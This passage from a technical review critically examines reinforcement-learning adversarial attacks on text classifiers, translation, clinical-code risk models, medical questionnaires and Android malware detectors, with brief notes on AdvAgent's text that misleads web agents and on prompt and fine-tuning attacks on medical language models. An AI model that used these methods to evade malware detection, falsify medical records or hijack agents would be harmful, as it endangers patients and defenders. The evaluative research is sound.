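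Wong tentatively attributes the collapse to sparse rewards, and the scores support this. One rewrite raised the "not spam" score thirteenfold, but only from 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the reward barely changed. A reward based on logarithms, like RIBA's, would have reflected the improvement. Training only on the 10% of emails that the filter classified least confidently produced better rewrites for a while, but the generator still collapsed.

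Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, first trained their generator on 5 million pairs of texts to produce paraphrases and misspellings, so it could produce usable text before reinforcement learning began. During reinforcement learning, the generator produced two versions of each original, one by sampling and one by always choosing the most likely next word. The second version's reward served as a baseline. Training made the sampled version more likely if its reward was higher than the baseline, and less likely otherwise.

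On IMDB film reviews, the attack cut a classifier's accuracy by 79%, from 90% to 18.5%. The same generator without reinforcement learning cut it by 38%, and DeepWordBug, which misspells words, cut it by 69%. On AG News, the reductions were 72%, 34% and 66%. Reinforcement learning doubled the generator's effect, which is good evidence that it helps. The attack's lead over simple misspellings was much smaller. Readers gave the altered text its original label 94.6% of the time, but rated its similarity to the original at only 1.9 out of 3.

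### Rewarding an attack on translation at every step

*A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2019) deals with sparse rewards by giving the agent feedback after every word. The agent reads a sentence from left to right and decides whether to replace each token. After each decision, a second network checks whether the altered sentence still matches the correct translation, and the agent gets a small "survival" reward if it does. If the sentence passes every check, the agent also gets a reward for the damage to the translation, measured by the relative fall in BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations.

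According to Zou and colleagues, an agent that receives frequent negative rewards tends to treat a reward of zero as the best it can get, and stops exploring. They therefore trained on batches of 50 sentences and gave the −1 penalty only when the attack failed on every sentence in the batch.

On Chinese-to-English translation, the agent lowered a transformer's BLEU score from 44.1 to 35.5. A search using the model's gradients did the same, and people rated both methods' altered sentences about equally close to the originals (3.8 and 3.9 out of 5).

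Training took about 30 hours on one graphics card, but the trained agent needs no queries to attack a new sentence. It also works on models it wasn't trained against. In Chinese-to-English, an agent trained on an older recurrent model lowered the transformer's score by 10.9 points, more than the agent trained on the transformer did. In English-to-German, it lowered the score by 4.9 points, half as much as the agent trained on the transformer.

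Zou and colleagues trained a reusable policy, but their attack is not quite black-box. It takes its replacement candidates from the target model's own word embeddings and uses those embeddings to initialise the agent. An outside attacker would need to get embeddings from somewhere else.

### A paraphraser with rules built into its reward

Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, started from a model that already wrote good paraphrases and trained it with REINFORCE. The model receives a reward when its paraphrase lowers the correct class's score, but none if the paraphrase fails any check on meaning, grammar or length. A penalty also grows as the model's word probabilities move away from the original paraphraser's, which discourages the collapse that Wong saw.

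The trained model generates 48 paraphrases of each text, and the attack succeeds if any of them passes the checks and is misclassified. The table compares this attack with word-level attacks under the same checks, on short film reviews and financial news. "Strongest word-level attack" means the one with the highest success rate.

| Attack | Success, film reviews | Mean queries | Success, financial news | Mean queries |
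|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphraser before training | 14.5% | 48 | 11.3% | 48 |
| Paraphraser after training | 85.5% | 48 | 88.1% | 48 |
| TextFooler | 67.7% | 52 | 50.9% | 72 |
| Strongest word-level attack | 93.9% | 976 | 91.2% | 1,331 |

The improvement from training is large, but the 48 queries don't include those used in training. In each pass through the data, every training text takes one query for the update and 48 to refresh its baseline. With 5,000 training texts, a single pass would take 245,000 queries. On film reviews, TextFooler needs only four more queries per text than the trained policy, so the attacker would have to attack about 61,000 texts to save as many queries as one pass uses. Compared with the strongest word-level attack, about 260 texts would be enough. Training takes several passes, so the real numbers are higher.

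The results also depended heavily on the random starting point, and the table shows the best of three runs for each setting. On a third task, classifying questions, three runs averaged 95.8%, so the method's good results don't come only from picking the best run.

During training, the model learned many ways to exploit the reward. It cut sentences short, repeated phrases, inserted phone numbers, padded the end with "and and and", or softened reviews by adding "nonetheless". Roth and colleagues added rules against very short texts and linking words such as "nonetheless", but allowed the other tricks if they passed the existing checks.

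In a small check on financial news, people judged that only 59% of the trained model's successful texts kept their original label, compared with 50% for the strongest word-level attack and 100% for the untrained paraphraser. Counting only texts that kept their label would lower the trained model's success rate from 88.1% to roughly 52%, which is probably closer to the true rate. However, the model found nearly 28 successful versions of each text on average, so an attacker willing to read them could often choose one that keeps the original label.

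### Learned attacks on text since 2021

An agent can avoid the problem of sparse rewards by imitating a search that already works. Chen, Su and Wei (2021), in *Multi-granularity Textual Adversarial Attack with Behavior Cloning*, trained an agent to copy a search algorithm's choices, and report that it needed significantly fewer queries. The agent has an example to follow at every step instead of waiting for a reward, but producing those examples requires running the query-heavy search first.

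Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) designed XARELLO, described in *Know Thine Enemy*, to test misinformation detectors. It comes closest to learning from past attacks as Zang and colleagues described it. XARELLO adapts to one target by learning from its successes and failures on earlier texts, which can greatly reduce the queries needed for each new text. However, *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) warns that an attacker may not be able to finish adapting if the provider updates the target often. That paper's own attack, TREPAT, does not use reinforcement learning.

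*CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), which presents a rewriting attack much like the one by Bethany and colleagues, rejects reinforcement learning. It argues that training needs frequent, informative rewards and a query at every iteration, which is impractical when a service charges for queries and limits their rate. It also says that several methods need examples of successful attacks to start from. REINFORCE doesn't strictly need them, but the generators described above worked much better when they started from a trained paraphraser. The first argument is convincing for a fact-checker that returns only true or false and allows ten queries.

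*The Silent Saboteur* (2025) still uses a learned policy to choose words, in an attack on systems that look up documents before answering a question. The attack first finds a vulnerable position in a document, then uses a policy network to score each candidate word together with the current state of the text. The original word is always among the candidates, so the policy can leave it unchanged. Because the scores depend on the state, the same word can score high in one context and low in another, which isn't possible with the fixed lists of Zang and colleagues.

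### Training attackers for safety tests

Developers also use reinforcement learning to look for failures in language models and in web agents, programs that carry out tasks on websites for a user. In *AdvAgent*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write text that misleads web agents, using only the agents' responses as feedback. They found that successful attacks were too rare, and reinforcement learning too unstable, to start with reinforcement learning, so they first trained the model on successful attacks and then on both successful and failed ones. The model succeeded in 97.5% of tests against an agent built on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current agents. As with RLAB, the number of queries matters less to a developer than to an outsider, and a developer can reuse the trained model on many test cases.

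## How do these attacks work on clinical codes, and how well?

A medical record can be written as an ordered series of visits V = [v₁, …, v_T], where each visit v_t is an unordered set of ICD diagnosis codes. A health-risk model gives this record a score F(V) between 0 and 1 for the chance that the patient will develop a certain disease. If the score is above a threshold, the model predicts the disease.

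MedAttacker, from Ye and colleagues, attacks models that take clinical codes as input. It combines saliency scores with a REINFORCE policy like the one Zang and colleagues used on sentences.

### Who could alter codes, and why?

Some providers already enter false codes for money through upcoding, which means billing for a more serious condition or a more expensive service than the real one. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) says this is arguably an adversarial attack on reimbursement algorithms, since it often involves finding subtle combinations of codes that affect the payment. The paper also cites an estimate that medical fraud of all kinds cost up to $272 billion in 2011.

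*Fourteen years of manifestations and factors of health insurance fraud, 2006–2020* includes the case of a patient who came in only for a tetanus booster. The nurse coded the visit as a consultation about a specific problem, with a diagnosis of back pain, which the patient denied having.

In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues considered who in the health system might have a reason to mislead its algorithms. According to AuntMinnie's news summary, *Are AI algorithms vulnerable to manipulation by users?*, sophisticated attacks on medical AI had not yet appeared, but deliberate upcoding was rampant.

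MedAttacker needs much more access than upcoding does. The attacker has to edit visits that may be years apart and at different clinics, and repeatedly query the model for scores. A clinic can miscode its own visits but usually not those from elsewhere. If an insurer only pays or refuses a claim, the clinic gets no scores, and every query would be another false claim. Someone who had broken into a records system would be better able to carry out the attack, as would a developer testing their own model.

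The motive also depends on what the model is for. A person applying for insurance might want a low risk score, while a provider who earns more for sicker patients would want a high one. Past fraud is good evidence that people would alter codes for money, but it doesn't show that they could run this attack.

*The Evolution of Automated Medical Billing With Artificial Intelligence* describes systems that compare billing codes with the notes from a visit and flag mismatches. These systems might catch a code that fools the risk model.

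### How MedAttacker chooses a change

The attacker first measures how much each visit and each code affects the score. The contribution of visit t is the change in the score when the model gets that visit after all the earlier ones:

$$\xi_t=F([v_1,\dots,v_t])-F([v_1,\dots,v_{t-1}]).$$

The attacker also computes the saliency score of every code in the full record. After normalisation, the contributions become the starting probabilities for choosing a visit, and the saliency scores become the starting probabilities for choosing a code within it. The attack then repeats these steps:

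1. Draw a visit, then draw a code from that visit.
2. Query the model with up to 10 other codes from the same ICD category in its place, and keep the one that moves the score furthest in the wanted direction.
3. Stop if the predicted label changes. Otherwise, make another substitution until the edit budget runs out.
4. If the attack has still not succeeded, use the changes in the score as rewards to update both sets of probabilities with REINFORCE, and start another episode.

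Suppose a model gives an empty record a score of 0.10, and the score rises to 0.20, 0.50 and 0.60 as the attacker adds three visits. The visits contribute 0.10, 0.30 and 0.10. Dividing each contribution by their total gives the visits starting probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If the second visit has two codes with saliency scores of 0.15 and 0.05, their probabilities within that visit are 0.75 and 0.25, so the attacker starts with the first code 45% of the time (0.6 × 0.75). If replacing that code with its best substitute lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.42, the reward is 0.18.

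Ye and colleagues don't say how they normalise the scores. Dividing by the total won't always give valid probabilities, because some contributions will be negative. Softmax will, but it would give the three visits probabilities of 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31, which is close to choosing uniformly at random.

The published formula for choosing a substitute also always picks the code that raises the score most, which is right only when the model predicts that the patient will stay healthy. For a patient with a high predicted risk, the attacker has to lower the score, so the formula's sign needs to be reversed.

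### Three substitutions in one record

Ye and colleagues illustrate the attack with a patient who has six visits and 23 codes. The target model, HiTANet, correctly predicted heart failure for this patient, with a score of 0.70. After MedAttacker made three substitutions, the score fell to 0.33 and the model predicted no heart failure.

| Visit | Original code | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 305.00, alcohol abuse | 303.93, alcohol dependence in remission |
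| 5 | 724.2, lumbago (pain in the lower back) | 723.8, a disorder of the neck region |
| 5 | 496, chronic airway obstruction | 491.8, a form of chronic bronchitis |

Ye and colleagues argue that the altered record still looks reasonable because each substitute comes from the same category as the original, but the details are less convincing. The altered record puts the patient's alcohol dependence in remission at the second visit but still lists alcohol abuse at the third and fourth. A relapse could explain this, though a careful reader might question it. The attack also changed the back problem to a neck problem and replaced the fifth visit's only two diagnoses.

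The new codes may also justify part of the change in the score. Alcohol abuse and alcohol dependence in remission are different conditions, and a good model might give them different risks. A fall from 0.70 to 0.33 still seems too large for these three changes, but nobody has established the right score for the altered record.

### Results on three diseases

Ye and colleagues used insurance claims from patients with and without heart failure, kidney disease or dementia. A quarter of the patients in each dataset had the disease. Records averaged about 40 visits, with four to five codes per visit. The attacker could make at most five substitutions and had access to at most 20 visits.

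The three target models were Retain, a recurrent network; SAnD, a transformer; and HiTANet, which also uses the timing of visits. The table compares MedAttacker with PWWS, the word-substitution attack, which Ye and colleagues adapted by treating visits as sentences and codes as words.

| Disease | Attack | HiTANet | Retain | SAnD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | PWWS | 19.97% | 8.77% | 2.81% | 10.52% |
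| Heart failure | MedAttacker | 23.05% | 8.98% | 3.46% | 11.83% |
| Kidney disease | PWWS | 19.69% | 9.13% | 14.18% | 14.33% |
| Kidney disease | MedAttacker | 21.89% | 8.84% | 12.93% | 14.55% |
| Dementia | PWWS | 25.09% | 14.26% | 5.38% | 14.91% |
| Dementia | MedAttacker | 26.83% | 14.68% | 4.40% | 15.30% |

These rates are percentages of all patients in the test set, including those the model had already got wrong, so they look lower than most of the rates for text. For example, if HiTANet was right about 80% of the heart-failure patients, MedAttacker's 23% rate means it fooled the model on 29% of those.

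Even so, the attack fails on most records. Full greedy search fooled Wang and colleagues' heart-failure model on every record, but it was allowed to add or remove any code. As with text, success seems to depend far more on which changes are allowed than on the search method.

MedAttacker has a higher average success rate than PWWS for all three diseases, but its lead is small. Across the three models, it succeeded in 11 more attacks out of 5,058 for kidney disease and 17 more out of 4,293 for dementia. Only the heart-failure gap is sizeable, at 73 more successes out of 5,544. MedAttacker chooses positions at random and draws its lists of substitutes at random from larger categories, so another run could easily change the smaller differences. Ye and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars.

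MedAttacker's whole lead over PWWS also comes from one target model, HiTANet. Across the three diseases, MedAttacker succeeded 119 more times than PWWS against HiTANet and 18 fewer times against the other two models combined. These results support the claim that MedAttacker works better than PWWS against HiTANet, but not Ye and colleagues' broader claim that it generalizes best to unknown models.

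Giving the attacker access to more visits raised the success rate about as much as allowing many more substitutions. Against HiTANet on heart failure, raising the limit from 5 to 15 substitutions increased the success rate from 23.05% to 30.52%. Keeping the limit at 5 but doubling the accessible visits to 40 increased it to 31.33%. An attacker who can access a patient's whole history is therefore a greater threat than one limited to a single clinic's records, even if they change few codes.

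### What does the learned policy add?

Ye and colleagues removed one part of the attack at a time and tested each version against HiTANet on the heart-failure records. The last column is calculated from their success rates.

| Version | Success rate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Full MedAttacker | 23.05% | 426 |
| Equal starting probabilities | 22.19% | 410 |
| No separate choice of visit | 20.83% | 385 |
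| Substitutes drawn at random | 18.02% | 333 |

Testing the substitutes and keeping the best one, which uses no reinforcement learning, matters most. Using the contribution and saliency scores as starting values adds less than one percentage point. If the scores were normalised with a softmax, this small gain would make sense, because the starting probabilities would be nearly equal.

The attack in the last row also did slightly worse than the one by Zang and colleagues, which succeeded on 347 of the same records without score-based starting values or a separate choice of visit. These results give no evidence that MedAttacker's way of choosing positions helps when it draws substitutes at random.

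No version was tested with learning turned off. That test would be useful because the learning rate is only 0.001. Suppose a visit has a 5% chance of selection and earns a return of 0.2. If the update acts directly on the probabilities, as Ye and colleagues describe, it adds 0.001 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05 = 0.004, so the chance rises to 5.4% before rescaling. With the same return, a code with a 25% chance would rise only to 25.08%. The policy therefore needs many episodes before its choices change much.

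### How many queries does the attack use?

The number of episodes also affects how many queries the attack needs, but Ye and colleagues don't report query counts in either this paper or the shorter version they published in 2022 at BIBM, a bioinformatics conference. The two versions give the same success rates, and both mention a setting of "l = 500" without defining it.

The query counts in the table are estimates for a failed attack on a record with 20 visits and 85 codes. They assume five substitutions, 10 substitutes per code and no reuse of earlier queries. The success rates pool all nine combinations of disease and model.

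| Attack | Estimated queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 136–221 | 7.0% |
| TextBugger | 136–221 | 6.7% |
| Ranking by saliency alone | 136 | 10.4% |
| PWWS | 941 | 13.1% |
| Zang and colleagues, 500 rounds | about 2,500 | 10.4% |
| MedAttacker, 1 episode | 156 | not reported |
| MedAttacker, 500 episodes | about 25,100 | 13.8% if l is the number of episodes |

MedAttacker uses about 106 queries to set its starting values and up to 50 in each episode. PWWS uses 936 queries before its first replacement and up to five after that. The range for DeepWordBug and TextBugger assumes that ranking takes one or two queries per code.

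MedAttacker would reach PWWS's query count after about 17 episodes. It would have made only 85 draws by then, about four per visit, so the policy could learn very little at this learning rate. Running 500 episodes would give the policy time to learn, but the attack would use up to 27 times as many queries as PWWS to gain 0.7 percentage points. The average would be lower because the attack would stop sooner on easy records, but most attacks failed, so most patients would require the full number of queries.

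A fair test would give both methods the same number of queries. PWWS could use the extra queries to keep several versions of the record or to reconsider earlier substitutions. For an attacker who pays per query, simple saliency ranking looks like the best value in the table, because it succeeds three-quarters as often as MedAttacker and might need less than a hundredth of the queries.

### Does access to the gradient help?

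Ye and colleagues also compared MedAttacker with LAVA, a white-box attack from *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019). LAVA combines a saliency map with the target model's attention weights, which indicate how much emphasis the model gives each part of the record. It aims to change few features and avoid detection. In its original tests, LAVA reduced a model's area under the precision-recall curve from 0.5 to 0.08. This measure is 1 when a model ranks every patient with the disease above every patient without it.

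Against Retain, LAVA succeeded on 12.34% of heart-failure patients and 10.85% of kidney-disease patients, compared with 8.98% and 8.84% for MedAttacker. On dementia, MedAttacker did better, with 14.68% compared with 11.39% for LAVA.

Ye and colleagues suggest that the dementia dataset was too small for the model to learn well, which made its gradients inaccurate. This explanation is doubtful because a white-box attacker computes the model's exact gradient and has to fool only that model, however badly it has learned. The dementia dataset is also only 15% smaller than the kidney disease dataset.

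A simpler explanation is that gradients poorly predict the effect of swapping whole symbols, as Lei and colleagues found with words. PWWS also beat LAVA on dementia, with 14.26%, so the advantage seems to come from testing real substitutes, which both black-box attacks do. LAVA also favors changes that are hard to detect, which may lower its success rate.

### Are transformers safer?

Ye and colleagues recommend building risk models from transformers. MedAttacker fooled SAnD, a transformer, on less than 5% of patients for heart failure and dementia, compared with 9% and 15% for Retain, a recurrent network. They attribute the difference to transformers processing all visits in parallel, which reduces the build-up of errors that can occur in a recurrent network.

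For kidney disease, however, both MedAttacker and PWWS fooled SAnD more often than Retain. MedAttacker succeeded on 12.9% of patients against SAnD and 8.8% against Retain. HiTANet, which also contains a transformer, was the easiest model to fool for all three diseases.

Judging by the random attack, the cause is probably that SAnD scored more of the kidney-disease patients close to its threshold than Retain did, so almost any change could flip their predictions. Five random substitutions flipped SAnD's prediction for 32 kidney-disease patients but Retain's for only 10. On heart failure, the counts were 7 for SAnD and 18 for Retain.

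A low success rate can also mean the model is poor. Three-quarters of these patients don't have the disease, so a model that gave everyone a score near zero would be 75% accurate, and its predictions would be almost impossible to flip. The published results don't include each model's accuracy before the attack, which would help rule this out. The advice to prefer transformers has little support, since it is based on one transformer that resisted attack on two of three diseases.

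### When is a substitute clinically plausible?

*SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) shows why a shared category isn't enough to make two codes interchangeable. ICD-9 codes 250.00 (type 2 diabetes) and 250.01 (type 1) have the same parent code, but the diseases have different causes and patients rarely have both. Closed and open hip fractures are also neighbours in the classification, but only an open fracture involves broken skin. A rule that accepts any code in the same category could allow either swap.

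SurvAttack therefore adds a statistical filter. It takes a code's neighbours in ICD-9, or in a similar classification for drugs, and keeps only those that appear in at least 75% of cases where the original code appears. This excludes the diabetes and fracture swaps.

The filter makes sense for adding a code alongside the original, but less sense for replacing it, because a replacement needs to fit the codes that remain. Two codes that doctors use as alternatives for the same illness would seldom appear together, so the filter would reject one as a replacement for the other, even though it may be the best substitute.

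SurvAttack also measures how similar the whole record is before and after a change. A neural network turns each version into an embedding, and SI is the cosine similarity of the two. If an edit changes the model's output by ΔF, its priority is

$$h=\Delta F\cdot e^{\lambda\,\mathrm{SI}},$$

where λ controls how much similarity matters. With λ = 10, an edit with a change of 0.25 and a similarity of 0.99 ranks above one with a change of 0.30 and a similarity of 0.95. The attacker works through the additions and removals in this order, and also considers replacing each code that is due for removal. An edit stays if it moves the output in the wanted direction and the total similarity remains at least 0.90.

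This is more informative than counting edits, but the network that measures similarity was originally trained to predict survival. It will therefore tend to give two records a high similarity score if they have similar implications for survival, even if a doctor would not see them as describing the same patient. In one example, SurvAttack made 11 edits to a record of 44 codes (two removals, four replacements and five additions), and the similarity was still 0.96.

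The most common additions were also obvious changes to the record. SurvAttack added a heart attack in 12.4% of attacks and another acute form of heart disease in 9.5%. The target models predicted how long patients would go before an acute kidney injury, and Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues cite research that found a heart attack raises the risk of this injury 2.6 times. A model that predicts an earlier injury after someone adds a heart attack to the record is responding correctly to false information. No change to the model could fix this without making its predictions worse for patients who really had heart attacks.

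Neither Ye and colleagues nor Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues report asking clinicians to judge the altered records. Morris and colleagues had people rate altered texts, and stricter rules based on those ratings removed most of the successful attacks. Similar rules could also remove most of the successful attacks on medical records.

### Reversing the order of urgency

A survival model mainly has to rank patients by how soon an event will happen. This is usually measured with the concordance index, or c-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order. If three patients have kidney injuries after 2, 4 and 6 years and the model predicts 3, 2.5 and 7 years, it gets two of the three pairs right, for a c-index of 0.67. Random ranking gives about 0.5.

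Many patients are censored, meaning that their data end before any injury occurs. SurvAttack lowers the predicted survival times of censored patients and raises those of patients with known injuries, so that people who stayed well while they were observed appear more urgent. It also tries to reverse the order among patients with known injuries. As described, it processes them from the shortest survival time to the longest and gives each a higher prediction than the last, but that would put them in the correct order. The experiments presumably did the opposite.

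The attack used records from 3,549 patients, of whom 565 had known injuries. The table shows the c-index when the attacker could alter every record. "Adapted PWWS" is the word-level attack modified for survival models.

| Target model | No attack | Random edits | Adapted PWWS | SurvAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.711 | 0.641 | 0.098 | 0.084 |
| DeepSurv | 0.693 | 0.564 | 0.074 | 0.057 |
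| N-MTLR | 0.624 | 0.475 | 0.278 | 0.059 |
| DeepHit | 0.653 | 0.332 | 0.079 | 0.069 |

A c-index below 0.1 means that the model now puts over 90% of the pairs in the wrong order. A failure this large requires an attacker who can edit thousands of records and already knows roughly which patients will fall ill and when. The result is more useful as a stress test than as a forecast of what a criminal would do. In the example with 11 edits, the predicted time fell from 6.0 to 4.3, when the true value was 6.9. That error is serious for one patient, but much less dramatic than the c-index suggests.

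SurvAttack did better than the adapted PWWS on all four models here, but the margin was wide only on N-MTLR. SurvAttack is a greedy attack with no learned policy, so its results also don't support using reinforcement learning.

Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues also use the attack to study which parts of a record most affect the models' predictions. More than half of the edits of each type were in the last of the five visits, and they conclude that this visit has the greatest effect. Another possible explanation is that the last visit contains more codes, as in the example, where it had 34 of the 44. Dividing the number of edits in each visit by its number of codes would separate the two explanations. *Susceptible temporal patterns discovery for electronic health records* similarly uses altered records from MIMIC-III, a hospital database, to find patterns over time that could help clinicians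 monitor patients.

### Questionnaires and medical language models

Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, attacked a questionnaire system that uses reinforcement learning, by changing the answers it receives. The system asks up to eight questions, choosing each one based on the earlier answers, and then predicts whether the person will die within four years.

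Averaged over seven perturbation budgets, the attacks' success rates on 1,000 correctly classified people ranged from 33% to 65%, depending on the method. But most were white-box attacks that used the model's gradient. The strongest, AutoAttack, normally includes Square Attack, a score-based black-box method. Liu's main text lists Square Attack as a component, but the table of settings lists only white-box methods. The study therefore gives no separate result for an attacker who sees only the model's scores.

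The budgets are also hard to interpret. Liu scaled every answer to run from −1 to 1, so the largest budget, 2.0, allows any answer to become any other. At the smallest budget, 0.1, success rates ranged from 18% to 37%. A change of 0.1 could move a person's age by about three years, which would still be a possible answer. But many questions have yes-or-no answers, coded as −1 or 1, so a value of −0.9 is not a possible answer. Unless the attack rounds such values to valid ones, its results at small budgets include inputs that the questionnaire could never produce.

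Liu used 247 medical rules to keep the changes realistic. The abstract reports a 97.6% success rate in generating clinically plausible samples. That figure is the share of 42 experimental set-ups, each a combination of attack and budget, that passed an initial check on allowed ranges, not the share of altered answers that a doctor would accept. Some of the example rules concern blood sugar and blood pressure, which don't appear in the published list of questions, so those rules can't have restricted anything.

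Liu's approach is still useful because explicit rules can catch contradictions that a shared category misses, such as a pregnant man. They could also require a patient's later visits to agree with an earlier diagnosis, which would have exposed the change from alcohol abuse to remission in MedAttacker's example.

An attacker can manipulate language models that give medical advice without changing any clinical codes. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* demonstrates attacks that change the model's instructions or its training data. The manipulated models recommended ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease, for instance. These attacks require control over the prompt or the training process, so their success is weak evidence of how such models would respond to a few false diagnosis codes in a record.

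## Can learned attacks keep programs, graphs and tables valid?

Many rules for programs, graphs and tables are easier to check than the meaning of a sentence or the plausibility of a medical record. A computer can test without human raters whether a graph has two separate parts or whether a monthly payment matches the size of the loan.

### Changing the description or the thing itself

Most models take as input features computed from an object, rather than the object itself. For example, the input to an Android malware detector is typically a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests a certain permission. If φ is the procedure that turns an object z into its list of features, the model's input is x = φ(z). A feature-space attack changes x directly, while a problem-space attack changes z and then computes the new x.

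Changing the feature vector x is much easier than changing the app z, but an attacker who wants to get malware past a detector needs an actual app. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) calls the difficulty of getting from x back to z the inverse feature-mapping problem. Suppose a malicious app makes money by sending text messages, and the detector has a feature for the permission to send them. Switching that feature from 1 to 0 might lower the malware score more than any other change, but without the permission the app can't do what the attacker wants. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) also points out that mapping an altered feature vector back can produce a program that doesn't work.

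Features can also be tied together. If a piece of code sets three features to 1, an attacker can't add that code to an app and set only the first. *PAD* (2023) discusses these "side-effect" features and reports that, in preliminary experiments, they did not notably weaken attacks on one widely used set of Android features. Side effects may therefore matter less to an attacker than the risk of breaking the program.

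According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), the feature mapping φ usually can't be differentiated either, so even a white-box attacker can't follow a gradient all the way back to a program. The attacker has to change the program itself and see how the score or label changes, as a black-box attacker does.

### Setting the probability of invalid actions to zero

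Action masking keeps a softmax policy from choosing an invalid action. The attacker replaces that action's score with a huge negative number before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions, the third of which is invalid. In it, the policy draws action 1 and receives a return of 1.

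| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 (invalid) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability without mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Score with mask | 1 | 1 | −100,000,000 | 1 |
| Probability with mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient without mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Gradient with mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The mask's number is a constant, so the update does not change the original score of action 3. The masked probabilities still change smoothly with the other scores, so the log-derivative identity holds and REINFORCE or PPO can train the policy as usual.

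The common alternative is to let the agent choose invalid actions and penalise it for them. Huang and Ontañón compared this with masking in a simple strategy game, where the agent had to select a unit before giving an order. The share of possible selections that were valid fell from 12.5% on the smallest map to 0.35% on the largest. The agent averaged 40 points on all four map sizes with a mask. When penalised instead, it reached 40 on the smallest map at the best setting, but never averaged more than 1 point on the others, because it rarely made a valid move it could learn from.

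The agent also needs the mask after training. When Huang and Ontañón removed it, the agent's average score on the largest map fell from 40 points to 17. Training without a mask can also suppress valid actions, according to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026). Lowering an action's probability where it is invalid also lowers it in situations the agent hasn't yet reached, including ones where the action would be valid, because the same network handles them all.

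A mask can enforce only rules that someone has written down, and it normally checks one action at a time. If two changes are valid only when made together, a mask that requires a valid object after every step will block both.

### Programs

Reinforcement learning was first applied to this problem on Windows programs. In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) gave an agent a list of changes meant to leave a program's behaviour intact. The agent repeatedly tried these changes against a detector to learn which sequences would get a malicious file accepted.

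As with word-substitution attacks, later papers often introduced a new search method and a new list of allowed changes together. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) kept the list fixed and compared only methods for choosing changes from it.

At each step, REPLICANT's policy uses the program's current features to choose whether to submit it to the detector or modify it further. To modify it, a second part of the policy picks a change from the list. A mask removes changes that would add nothing or conflict with the program, and prevents the policy from submitting the same version twice in a row. Each modification and each failed submission carries a 1-point penalty, and the reward for a success is larger than all the penalties in an episode combined.

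The attacker uses PPO to train this reusable policy on a surrogate detector, which was trained on different data from the target's. During the attack, the target returns only "benign" or "malicious". McFadden and colleagues tested seven Android detectors with three sets of features, allowing 20 queries per program. In the table, "matched" means the surrogate and target were the same type of detector, with the same features and training period. The last two columns average over all 1,764 combinations of surrogate and target.

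| Attack | Success, matched | Mean queries, matched | Success, all combinations | Mean queries, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 3.6 | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| APG | 77.7% | 6.5 | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% | 10.6 | 61.5% | 10.6 |
| EvadeDroid | 69.7% | 9.9 | 56.6% | 11.7 |
| Random choices | 62.6% | 10.0 | 59.4% | 10.4 |

The three named rivals use a surrogate's scores to choose changes separately for each program. The last row uses REPLICANT's procedure, including the mask, but makes every decision at random. This random version did about as well as two of the rivals, so most of the success evidently comes from the list of changes and the repeated tries. Training adds 19 percentage points and reduces the number of queries by three per program. This is much better evidence that learning helps than the results on clinical codes, where nobody tested the attack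 with learning turned off.

McFadden and colleagues also adapted five reinforcement-learning agents from attacks on Windows programs. REPLICANT beat them by 5.6 to 22.2 points, so the agent's design also matters.

They then compared two ways of using what the attacker had learned on the surrogate. In policy transfer, the trained policy attacks the target itself. In sample transfer, the policy produces programs that fool the surrogate, and the attacker then sends those programs to the target. Policy transfer succeeded on 78.8% of programs and sample transfer on 43.3%. When the surrogate differed from the target in its design, features and training period, the rates were 73.0% and 41.3%.

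The comparison favours the policy, because it has up to 20 tries while each finished program apparently gets one. On average, the policy needed up to three queries to overtake sample transfer. Random choices with 20 tries also beat sample transfer, by 16 points, so nearly half of the policy's lead may come from the extra tries. A fairer test would send 20 different finished programs to the target.

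The policy doesn't seem to learn much from the target's replies during an attack. Its state contains the program's current features but no record of rejections, so the only effect of a "malicious" reply is that the attack continues. During training on the surrogate, the policy learned a good order in which to make changes.

The 78.8% success rate depends heavily on the data. The main tests used malware from the year after the target's training data, and detectors get worse as malware changes. The success rate was 70.0% on malware from the same year as the training data and 95.4% on malware from three years later. A stricter rule for labelling apps as malware raised the main result to 94.1%. REPLICANT still came first under that rule, so its lead over the other attacks is better established than any particular success rate.

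McFadden and colleagues judged success by calculating each change's effect on the features, not by running the altered apps. The claim that the apps still work therefore depends on the list of changes and the mask. This is reasonable if every listed change preserves behaviour, but a mistake in the list would affect every attack in the table.

### Graphs

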